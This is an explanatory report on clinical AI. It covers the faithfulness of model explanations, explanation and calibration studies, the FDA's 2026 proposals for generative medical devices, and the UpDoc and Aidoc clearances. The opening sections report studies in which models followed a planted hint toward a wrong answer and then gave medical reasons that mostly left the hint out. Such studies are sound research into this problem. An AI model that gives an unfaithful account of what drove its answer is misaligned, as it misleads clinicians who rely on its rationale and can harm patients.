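Afolabi and colleagues had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 100 exam questions in up to five steps, each including a phrase copied from the question. They then blanked out one phrase at a time and ran the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This doesn't prove the other steps were invented. If a patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray, a doctor would still have plenty of evidence to diagnose pneumonia without the cough.

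The researchers got a clearer result by adding a hint stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. They gave medical reasons for an answer that the hint had largely determined. A referral letter with a mistaken diagnosis could have a similar effect in practice, although the study didn't test that and newer models may resist hints better.

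Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar removal test with six models and 150 questions. One case concerned a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition, and listed all three features among its reasons. Removing the small jaw and cleft palate from the case description left the answer unchanged, but removing the heart defect changed it. Overall, 23.3% of the concepts the models cited changed the answer when removed.

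Cited concepts mattered less often for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues think that models often reach the right answer by a shortcut and construct the explanation afterwards. The difference could also arise because wrong answers are probably less stable, and an unstable answer may change after almost any edit, which would give it a high score on this test. In the same study, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Asking a second model to confirm a diagnosis therefore gives a doctor little assurance about the reasons for it.

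These tests examine only the model's inputs and outputs. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical work that compared a model's internal processing with its written reasoning. Some developers acknowledge this uncertainty. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, warns readers not to treat its own reasoning traces as faithful explanations.

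A model's explanation could still help a doctor think even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from text and scans.

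| Output shown | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) |
|--|--|--|--|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step rationale | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The rationale group did best, but it also received slightly better diagnoses. An analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors still favoured the rationale. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the rationale had no significant effect, though an effect would have been harder to detect with fewer cases.

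Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the rationale helped radiologists catch the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the rationale is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with a rationale, 25.0% to 30.6% with little or no explanation, and 63.3% to 80.0% with the list. Whether the rationale was correct hardly seemed to matter. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it in 90.8% of cases with a correct rationale and 94.0% with an incorrect one.

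Other studies of explanations also give mixed results. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. In dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, described in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Outside medicine, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that persuasive explanations made people rely more on AI but did not make their decisions more accurate.

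The best result for rationales comes from law school admission questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw a model's rationale were 72.5% accurate, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. They also recovered from more of the model's errors (47.5% against 27.5%). The rationale may have helped because these questions contain everything needed to check it. A clinician checking a rationale may need a fact from deep in the patient's record or from a test that nobody has ordered.

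### Stated confidence

Stated confidence can be well or badly calibrated, just like a predicted risk. To measure this, researchers often sort answers into ten bands of confidence, compare the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers, and add up the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a tool gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 70% confidence, of which 28 are right. Accuracy is 10 points below confidence in the first group and equal to it in the second. The calibration error is therefore only 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06, even though 12 of the 100 answers were wrong at 90% confidence. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts confident errors separately.

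Researchers tested five models on 500 medical exam questions. GPT-5 was 82% to 84% accurate and slightly underconfident. In another test, the researchers replaced the correct option with one stating that there was not enough information to answer. Some models still chose wrong answers with high confidence. The new option was not strictly true, since the case hadn't changed, but choosing it was much safer than giving a confident wrong diagnosis.

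A model that does well overall can still fail on particular kinds of cases. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was usually underconfident, with average confidence of 75% to 85% in conditions where it was always right. When signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression competed and the information conflicted, it was right in only four of nine trials, but its average confidence was still 72.8%. Nine trials is a very small sample, but a doctor would have had little reason to treat an answer at 73% confidence differently from one at 75%.

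Calibration also varies between models. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that every open-source model it tested on medical images was overconfident, and that larger models were no better. A training method in *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) cut the share of answers that were wrong but labelled high confidence from 17.4% to 3.1% in a test on 50 cases.

There is less evidence that showing users the model's confidence improves decisions. In the law school experiment, people who saw the model's probabilities were 47.0% accurate, about the same as those who saw only its answer. They rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones. Confidence may be more useful to developers, who can set a threshold below which the tool gives no answer and refers the case to a person.

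### Two patients with misleading rationales

Suppose a woman and a man arrive at a hospital short of breath, and a tool gives a diagnosis for each with all six kinds of explanation. The woman had a knee replacement ten days ago and has a clot in her lung. The tool diagnoses the clot correctly, but its rationale mentions a swollen calf, which she doesn't have and nobody recorded. The man has crackles in his lungs, a slight fever and a hazy chest X-ray. The tool diagnoses pneumonia and describes all three findings accurately, but he has heart failure. The rationale leaves out his recent four-kilogram weight gain and very high BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart.

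| Explanation | Woman: right diagnosis, invented calf swelling | Man: wrong diagnosis, persuasive rationale |
|--|--|--|
| Heatmap | Little, as her X-ray may look normal | Little, as both diseases affect the lungs |
| Influential inputs | Surgery and low oxygen but no calf swelling, which exposes the mismatch | Perhaps the low weight given to BNP |
| Cited sources | A true statement that clots can cause leg swelling, but no evidence that she has any | An accurate passage on pneumonia, which makes the error more convincing |
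| Written rationale | The false fact, if somebody checks her leg or her record | No false facts, only an omission |
| Reasoning trace | Perhaps where the swelling came from | Perhaps a mention of BNP that the answer ignores |
| Stated confidence | No sign of the invention | A warning only if the figure is low |

The woman's doctor can catch the invented detail by looking at her leg, but might then reject a correct diagnosis. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) reports a similar problem with a real model. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a rare neurological condition that most participants given the case had missed, but its reasoning was incoherent and didn't support the diagnosis with evidence. The paper concludes that physicians are unlikely to adopt such answers without a clear justification.

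The man is in more danger because everything his doctor checks will be true. Linking each fact to its place in the record would expose the invented calf swelling but not the omitted BNP. To catch that omission, the tool would have to list the findings that count against its answer, and that list could be incomplete too.

### Whether explanation or validation matters more

One view is that nobody can responsibly use advice whose basis is hidden. Doctors have to justify treatment to patients and sometimes to a court, and patients need reasons to challenge a decision. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* argues for a moderate version of this view, in which clinicians don't need to follow every computation but do need reasons that fit accepted medical thinking. High-risk decisions would need fuller reasons than low-risk screening. The American exemption for software whose basis a professional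 can review relies on a similar idea.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never relied entirely on understanding how treatments work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain how lithium steadies mood, but they had evidence that both drugs worked. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam took a similar position in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), arguing that existing methods can't reliably explain individual decisions and that rigorous validation is a more direct route to safety. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) adds that explanations can make users worse at detecting errors.

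The comparison with drugs is weaker than it sounds for most of today's tools. Lithium is the same substance in every box, but a supplier can change a model overnight. Drug makers also have to run trials, while Lunde found evidence on patient outcomes for only three authorised AI devices. The comparison is a good argument for more trials, but it doesn't justify using a tool that has neither trials nor explanations.

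Validation also can't show whether a tool is right about an individual patient. A tool that is right 95% of the time may still have used another patient's blood result. A fluent rationale might not reveal the mistake, and might discourage the doctor from looking for it. It is more useful for the tool to display the blood result with its date and the name of the patient it came from. The doctor can then catch the error and the patient can dispute it, even if nobody understands how the model works.

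The evidence favours basing the decision to use a tool on validation. Explanations serve the narrower purpose of helping people find errors in particular answers, and they don't always do so. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Developers should therefore test the explanation as part of the product. In their checklist, Muneer and colleagues ask for evidence that the explanation is faithful and robust, and for a study of how it affects clinicians' ability to detect errors. Developers could measure that effect in a test with planted errors by showing the explanation to only half of the clinicians.

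## What evidence the FDA asks for and what it proposes to ask

If a product is a device, its developer can apply for authorisation after testing it with clinicians or patients and giving them a way to check its answers. In the United States, the evidence required depends on how risky the device is and whether a similar one is already on the market. American law sorts devices into three classes: Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk).

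| Route | When a maker uses it | What the maker has to show | Usual evidence for AI software |
|--|--|--|--|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already on the market | The new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective | Tests on past cases, sometimes with a study of doctors using the tool |
| De Novo | No similar device exists and the risk is low or moderate | The benefits outweigh the risks, given the controls that the FDA sets | The same kinds of tests, often with more clinical data |
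| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence | Clinical studies of the device itself |

About 96% of the AI devices on the FDA's list went through 510(k) clearance, which compares a new device with an existing one, called the predicate. The maker generally doesn't have to show that either device improves patients' health.

When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new category of device and sets special controls, such as particular tests or warnings. Rivals can then cite the device as a predicate in their own 510(k) submissions, so the first company pays for much of the groundwork. The FDA cleared the diabetes app UpDoc through 510(k), but a broad diagnostic model would have no obvious predicate.

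For conventional AI software, the core of the evidence is often one test on past cases. Suppose a company makes software that flags possible bleeding on head CT scans. It collects old scans from several hospitals, asks radiologists to decide which ones show a bleed, and runs the software on them. If the software flags 360 of 400 bleeds, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.03

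The true sensitivity is therefore probably between 87% and 93%. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has noted that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly in this way or with fixed benchmarks. Such tests give a baseline, but they weren't designed to predict how a device behaves in a busy clinic where conditions keep changing.

### Why a representative sample is hard to draw

The margin of error is only meaningful if the 400 scans resemble those the software will later analyze. That is a reasonable assumption for head CTs, but a much less reasonable one for a tool that accepts any typed question.

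Before launch, a developer doesn't know what people will ask a general medical tool, and their questions will change as they find out what it can do. This is a bigger difficulty than the number of possible questions. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient already give more than a million combinations, but pollsters can describe a country of 300 million people from a sample of 1,000 because they know whom they are sampling from.

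Conversations add another problem, because each answer affects the next question. A developer can't just replay a recorded consultation. If the new model asks about a rash where the original doctor asked about a cough, the recording won't contain the patient's answer. Scoring is also harder than for a scan, where the question is whether a bleed is present. There may be several good ways to advise someone with back pain, and a reply can be accurate in every sentence yet leave out an essential warning.

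### What the FDA published in August

The FDA set out a possible answer on 18 August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, and the FDA says on its page for the paper that it is not describing the evidence it will expect in future applications. The agency also leaves open whether its existing legal powers cover these ideas or it would need new ones. A company that applies now must still use one of the three existing routes.

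The ideas could still affect decisions before they become guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance took years longer. Meanwhile, policy developed through decisions on individual products. The agency first accepted plans for future software changes in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them. Decisions on the first few generative devices may set precedents in the same way.

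### The risk grid

The FDA proposes to place each generative function on a grid with two axes. One axis is how independently the function acts. It runs from giving information without pushing the user towards any action, as a heart risk score does, through giving information that directs an action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the agency's examples, four of which show how the axes work together.

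| What the software does | How independently it acts | If it is wrong |
|--|--|--|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Directs an action | Limited harm |
| Advises someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department | Directs an action | Severe harm |
| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts on its own | Less harm than in the stroke example |
| Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts on its own | Severe harm |

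The chest pain adviser only provides information, but the FDA places it high on the grid because a wrong answer could be fatal. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a reply would not make it less directive. The agency would also judge a conversation by where it could realistically lead, since a chat can begin with general facts and end with instructions. Functions for patients may rate higher on the consequences axis because patients are less able to check the output. Sending everybody to the emergency department would also count as harm.

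In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this reading, the software's independence represents the probability of harm, because errors are more likely to reach the patient when nobody supervises the software.

But independence is a rough substitute for probability, because it leaves out how often the software is wrong and how often the supervisor notices. If an autonomous tool were wrong in 1% of cases, 10 errors would reach patients in every 1,000 cases. If a supervised tool for the same task were wrong in 5% of cases and doctors caught 60% of its errors, 20 would reach patients. The supervised tool would be lower on the grid but do twice as much damage. Supervision can also fail badly, as the mammogram experiment showed. The FDA could reduce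 this problem by asking for evidence that supervision works before giving a developer credit for it.

Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how the grid relates to the three legal classes or how much evidence each part of it would require. The grid also doesn't help a developer decide whether its product is a device.

### The competency approach

The FDA is considering an approach to generative devices that resembles how doctors are licensed. Medical schools and licensing boards examine doctors' knowledge and skills and supervise their practice for some years before licensing them, without testing them on every patient they might meet. Under the FDA's approach, a developer would first run non-clinical benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical settings. The amount of testing would depend on the device's position on the grid.

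The FDA lists ten elements, in four groups, that the benchmarks could cover. Developers would choose which elements to use based on the device's intended use and risk.

| Group | Element | What the tests would look for |
|--|--|--|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Timely escalation as a patient gets worse, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and to drift in long conversations, without refusing proper questions |
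| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Use of current guidelines, drug interactions and the needs of special groups |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Useful follow-up questions and a full list of possible diagnoses |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, correct units and detection of implausible values |
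| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clear and kind language, without pressure or encouragement of blind trust |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Consistent answers when the wording or the order of the facts changes |
| Generalisability | Performance in subgroups | Results by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agentic behaviour | Planning and using other software | Detection of tool errors and a pause for human approval before irreversible steps |

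The list addresses several weaknesses of exam-style benchmarks, such as their failure to test whether a model asks for missing facts. The FDA would also test the product as users will see it, not just the underlying model. This is sensible because the software around a model can change its score considerably, as it did for GPT-5.4.

According to Innolitics, the FDA is also open to benchmarks shared across companies. Reviewers could then compare scores across applications, which is difficult when each company writes its own test. But the FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks have problems with contamination, saturation and unrepresentative cases. Developers would also have a strong reason to train for a shared benchmark, so it would probably need private questions that an independent body replaces regularly.

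A deeper problem with the comparison to doctors is that a high score on some tasks is weaker evidence about untested tasks for a model than for a person. An exam can sample a small part of medicine because human abilities tend to go together. A doctor who can manage complicated kidney failure can almost certainly convert milligrams to grams, so nobody needs to check. Language models are less predictable. In the experiment by Bedi and colleagues, a small change to the answer options sharply lowered their accuracy.

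The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) makes a related objection. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, wants tests of specific tasks under defined conditions, with a statement of where the system performs reliably and where it doesn't. It opposes broad claims of "competency", which could suggest that a device has human-like ability. The FDA partly meets this objection by tying the choice of elements to the intended use. The two approaches might lead to nearly the same tests for a narrow-purpose tool, but they differ more for a general diagnostic tool, whose tasks nobody can list in full.

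### Five ways to confirm the results

Benchmarks may not show how people use a device or how it fits into a clinic. The FDA therefore describes five forms of clinical confirmation, which become more rigorous and generally expose patients to more risk:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the developer runs the device on past inputs from real patients and may add synthetic cases where data are scarce.
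2. In a shadow deployment, the device runs unseen on live cases.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients and use the device.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's handling of real cases, with or without knowing where the answers came from.
5. In a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial, clinicians or patients use the device in actual care.

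The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. That would spare makers of low-risk products a large expense, but it would be risky to let the evaluation of a diagnostic tool stop at the fourth step. Clinicians who review an answer afterwards can judge whether it was sound, but they can't show whether a tired colleague would have followed it. In the Nairobi trial, clinical officers often didn't follow sound advice.

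Testing patient-facing tools with actors has a similar limitation. A trained actor knows the script and is less likely to leave out an important symptom than the untrained participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues. A developer could get closer to ordinary use by recruiting untrained people and recording what they decide to do, as that trial did.

Lenz considers all five methods reasonable and notes that they have precedents with other devices. Deciding how many cases each needs is harder. The FDA concedes that studies of this kind may have too few participants to measure traditional effectiveness endpoints, and it has asked for advice on sample sizes. Lenz also thinks the agency has skipped the earlier question of how to write design requirements for a product whose outputs vary and which may keep changing, because the pass mark should follow from those requirements.

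### Who judges the answers

Testing a model that writes free text means deciding which of thousands of answers are acceptable. According to the FDA's summary of a 2024 meeting of its digital health committee, the agency's Aldo Badano described three options: benchmarks, expert evaluation and evaluation by another model. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between rigour, practicality and the ability to test at scale. Doctors can catch subtle errors, but they are slow and expensive.

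The August paper would allow a language model to act as the judge. The agency wants any judge, human or model, to be independent of both the device maker and the company that developed the underlying model. Innolitics, which sells engineering and regulatory services to makers of such devices, has argued for using models as judges since 2024. It suggests clinicians could label 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, and the developer could use those labels to prepare a model to judge the rest.

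This could work well for common faults such as missing findings or unclear wording, but the clinicians' 1,000 reports would include too few rare, severe errors to test how well the judge detects them. If 1% of reports contain such an error, the sample includes only about ten. Even if the judge catches nine of those, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, which is far too wide a range for a safety claim. The developer could narrow the range by adding several hundred reports with known severe errors to the judge's test. It should also have clinicians reread a random sample of the reports that the judge passed.

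A judge model from an independent company could still accept the device's errors, because both companies may have trained their models on much of the same medical text.

### Better than which doctor

The FDA also has to decide how well a tool must perform. Digital Health Insights raises the question of whether a generative tool should be allowed to revise a list of possible diagnoses, as doctors do, or should have to give the right answer the first time. For many devices, the agency suggests comparing performance with that of a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or with that of "a median clinician in practice".

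The choice could decide whether a device passes. Suppose each doctor diagnoses 70% of a set of cases correctly and their errors are independent. A panel of three that goes by majority vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

A tool that gets 75% of cases right would be more accurate than the typical doctor but less accurate than the panel. In practice, doctors tend to struggle with the same cases, so the panel's advantage would usually be smaller, though discussion among its members might increase it.

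The median clinician is a more realistic comparison if the alternative to the tool is one busy doctor, but can be very easy to beat on hard cases. In Microsoft's study, a tool that solved only 40% of the complex cases would have beaten the generalists. The comparison should use the clinicians who would otherwise treat those patients, usually specialists.

An average can hide dangerous mistakes, so the FDA could require two results, one for overall accuracy and one for severe errors. For a tool that assists doctors, comparing their performance with and without it would be more useful.

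### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments offering a wide range of advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies all commented.

Industry's best argument is about products near the boundaries between the grid's categories. The Chamber supports the two axes in principle but says the FDA has not given companies or reviewers a consistent way to place a product on them. If a small difference in wording moves a product into a much more demanding category, companies will design products around the boundary instead of the risk. The Chamber asks for objective criteria, worked examples from different areas of medicine, and requirements that rise gradually. These requests are fair,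 and the FDA could meet them without lowering its standards.

The Chamber is less persuasive when it asks the FDA not to presume that patient-facing tools carry more risk. It rightly says that a tool that collects information for a patient to discuss at a later appointment is much safer than one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. But a developer could rebut the presumption by showing that a clinician will review the information before anyone acts on it. The trial by Bean and colleagues suggests that the presumption is justified when no clinician does so.

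Doctors and hospitals are more concerned about who does the work and who takes the blame. The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. The provider groups that Vaidya describes want developers to be responsible for safety and performance. Their case is strongest for faults that no single doctor could detect, such as a model that performs worse for people with a particular accent. A doctor would see only a few odd answers, but a developer with data from hundreds of clinics could find the pattern.

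Hospitals also differ greatly in what they can afford to check. The American Hospital Association's *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026) says that the association filed its advice on 19 October, the last day for comments. In an earlier FDA consultation, on how AI devices perform after launch, the association asked the agency to concentrate on higher-risk devices and sought help with the lack of money and infrastructure at rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients, as 24x7 Magazine reports. If authorisation leaves most of the checking to hospitals, errors are most likely to go unnoticed at these ones.

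In that same consultation, patients called for stronger reporting of problems after launch, according to Healthcare Dive. Patients bear the harm when a device fails, and they usually can't tell whether others have had the same problem. Device companies opposed universal monitoring requirements and preferred the FDA's existing rules. Their objection makes sense for a low-risk tool, which could cost more to monitor than it is worth, but it is a poor argument against reporting problems with tools that diagnose or treat.

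AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, and the American College of Radiology already disagreed over whether the existing rules suffice. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that AdvaMed thought the FDA had enough power before and after a product's launch, while the College said the agency needed to update its pathways for generative AI.

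The legal doubts concern specific parts of the FDA's proposals. Lenz, a device regulation specialist writing on the FDA Law Blog, thinks that the proposals for testing before launch appear to fit existing processes, but that those for monitoring afterwards may need new powers. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring later. If it can't enforce the monitoring, patients would be left with the extra uncertainty and no reliable safeguard. The Chamber also argues that a device's position on the grid can't by itself determine its class or route to market, because the statute and existing regulations already govern both.

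The FDA does not appear to have issued draft guidance or a formal response since the comment period closed. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance, but Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

### TEMPO lets some devices start earlier

A few generative devices can already reach patients without authorisation through TEMPO, the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes for Digital Health Devices Pilot. The FDA announced the voluntary pilot on 5 December 2025, according to Jones Day's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices*. Companies can supply their devices for care covered by ACCESS, a Medicare payment model for chronic conditions, while the FDA reviews data from their use.

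Medical Device Network reported that the FDA was looking for around ten manufacturers for the pilot and planned to begin in January 2026. The devices must help manage certain illnesses, including cardiometabolic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. The pilot also covers mental health, since the FDA selected a therapy device from the company Limbic. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Giese, 2026) describes the device as agentic, meaning it can carry out several steps towards a goal. The paper draws lessons from the company's public evidence, which includes prospective clinical testing.

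Selection for the TEMPO pilot is another case of enforcement discretion, not authorisation. It does not mean that the FDA has found the product safe and effective.

The pilot could still produce evidence that the FDA needs, because it will involve real patients and ordinary use. How much the agency learns will depend on whether the companies compare their patients with similar people who don't use the device. Many people seek help for depression when they feel at their worst, and some would improve over the next few months anyway. Without a comparison group, that improvement could look like an effect of the device.

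## Two authorised products and the evidence behind them

On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a diabetes app that uses a language model to talk to patients about their insulin. Fifteen days later it cleared Aidoc's triage tool for abdominal CT scans, which runs on the company's CARE foundation model. The FDA cleared both through its 510(k) process, which compares a new device with an older one, and has published records of both decisions.

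### How UpDoc works

People with type 2 diabetes who start insulin often need several dose changes before their blood sugar settles. UpDoc works out these changes between appointments, following a plan that the patient's clinician enters in a web portal. The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood sugar and the rule for adjusting the dose.

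Patients type, chat or talk to the app to report their readings, meals, symptoms and the doses they took. The software's Conversation Service collects this information. Its Clinical Service then applies the clinician's rule to compute the next dose, and the same readings always produce the same dose. Suppose the rule is to add 2 units if the average morning reading over three days is above 130. The app will instruct a patient who takes 20 units and reports 150, 160 and 155 to take 22.

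The company summary that the FDA (2025) released with its clearance letter describes two main safeguards. Unless the clinician sets a different limit, the software can't change a dose by more than 20% at a time. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention, without trying to diagnose the cause.

The language model can still cause harm by passing on wrong facts. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) identifies this, rather than the model inventing a dose, as the main risk of such a design. If a patient says "68" and the model records 168, the fixed rule could raise the insulin of someone whose blood sugar is already too low. The 20% limit would make the mistaken increase smaller but wouldn't prevent it.

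### What UpDoc had to show

The evidence is set out in FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, which is six pages long.

| Item | What the FDA recorded |
|--|--|
| Older device for comparison | d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator from the company Hygieia |
| Non-clinical performance | "Not applicable" |
| Clinical studies | "Not applicable" |
| Human factors (usability) | Patients and clinicians could perform all critical tasks safely |
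| Software documentation | Specifications, tests, risk analysis and cybersecurity, at the level for software of "major" concern |
| Changes approved in advance | "Six categories", of which the FDA lists five |

UpDoc tested its software, security and usability, which its summary lists as non-clinical tests. The company states that it performed no clinical testing.

This is defensible for the dose calculation, because d-Nav has the same intended use and a tester can work out the correct dose for any set of readings and check that the software gives it. It is harder to defend for the conversation, because d-Nav's patients enter their data on a keypad or from a linked glucose meter, and UpDoc names voice and chat as a key difference between the products. Neither document gives an error rate for voice entry or the number of people in the usability studies. The FDA may have seen these figures,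 since public summaries leave a lot out.

In December 2022, Stanford researchers finished a randomised trial of a related system, a voice-based AI for managing basal (long-acting) insulin. Innolitics traces UpDoc to that work. However, UpDoc first spoke publicly about using language models in January 2024, so the trial probably provides little evidence about its current conversational software.

The five categories of approved change are default settings and clinical definitions, new insulin products, extra dosing features, the user interface, and new ways of entering data. The company's summary also lists five, so "six" is probably a mistake. Every change must pass all the software tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs give the same dose. None of the categories explicitly covers replacing the language model, although a new model could be more or less accurate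 at interpreting what patients tell it.

### Why the FDA may not count UpDoc as generative AI

Neither document contains the term "language model". The FDA classifies UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, under a regulation originally meant for lung function calculators. Six months after the clearance, UpDoc (2026) announced the product as a first for language models, but the FDA's count of generative devices stayed at zero.

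MedTech Dive wrote that no medical device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way", which suggests how both could be right. The FDA may regard the dose calculation as the medical function and the conversation as just another way to enter data.

The FDA's keyword search for AI devices may also simply have missed the app, because UpDoc's summaries don't contain the words "artificial intelligence". On the day of the announcement, Innolitics also wondered whether the company was referring to a newer clearance that the FDA had not yet published. Steptoe later took the company to mean the December clearance. The FDA could clear this up by stating whether a language model that only collects data makes a device generative. Other companies will want to know, because UpDoc's design is an obvious one to copy.

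### Aidoc's test on 1,769 scans

Aidoc's tool checks CT scans for 11 urgent problems, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and injuries to the liver, spleen and kidneys. When it detects a possible case, it sends the radiologist an alert with a small, low-quality preview image. It does not mark the original scan or move any other scan down the queue, and the radiologist still reads every scan in full.

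The older device in this case was Aidoc's own tool for aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. That tool also contained a model fine-tuned from a foundation model, so the new application mainly extended the approach from one finding to 11. Aidoc locked the model before testing, so it doesn't keep learning in use. The FDA did not authorise a plan for future changes.

The main evidence was a retrospective study, which the FDA (2026) published in summary. Aidoc collected 1,769 scans from six American sites and used 280 of them to test each finding, so many scans counted towards more than one finding. About half of the scans for each finding showed it. Three senior radiologists decided which ones did, and the company kept the test scans separate from its training scans.

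Average sensitivity, the share of real problems that the tool flagged, was 97%. Average specificity, the share of scans without the problem that it correctly did not flag, was 98%. Sensitivity was lowest for kidney stones that block the flow of urine, at 94.0% (95% interval 88.9% to 97.2%), and highest for spleen injuries, at 99.3%. Aidoc's goal was at least 80% for both measures, and the tool scored well above that on every finding.

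Aidoc also found that alerts took an average of 45 seconds to arrive, compared with about 11 seconds for the older tool, and described the two times as comparable. It did not test whether radiologists read urgent scans sooner or whether patients got faster treatment.

### Why most alerts can be false

These results are good, but they don't mean that 97% or 98% of alerts are right. That share depends on how common the problem is. Suppose a hospital runs the tool on 10,000 scans and 1% of them show appendicitis:

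- 100 scans show appendicitis, and the tool flags 0.97 × 100 = 97 of them.
- 9,900 scans do not, and the tool wrongly flags 0.02 × 9,900 = 198 of them.

The share of alerts that are right is therefore

97 ÷ (97 + 198) ≈ 0.33

When about 1% of a hospital's scans show the problem, only about a third of the alerts are right. The same accuracy would make about 98% of alerts right in the study, where about half of the scans showed the problem. Companies have a good reason to include so many scans with the problem, since a random sample of 280 would contain only about three.

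The tool has four other settings for each finding, which trade missed cases against false alerts. The same calculation for abdominal and pelvic abscesses, again assuming that 1% of 10,000 scans show one, gives very different results:

| Setting | Abscesses flagged, out of 100 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|--|--|--|--|
| Most sensitive | 99 | 1,267 | 7% |
| Default | 95 | 426 | 18% |
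| Most specific | 94 | 139 | 40% |

The most specific setting would produce about two-thirds fewer false alerts than the default and miss roughly one more abscess. The extra miss is well within the study's margin of error.

False alerts also add up across findings. If the tool wrongly flags 2% of scans for each of the 11 findings and the errors are independent, the chance that a scan with none of these problems gets at least one false alert is

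1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20

A hospital that scans 100 such patients a day would see about 20 flagged. The errors may cluster on the same difficult scans, which would lower the number, but the FDA's summary gives results by finding, not by scan.

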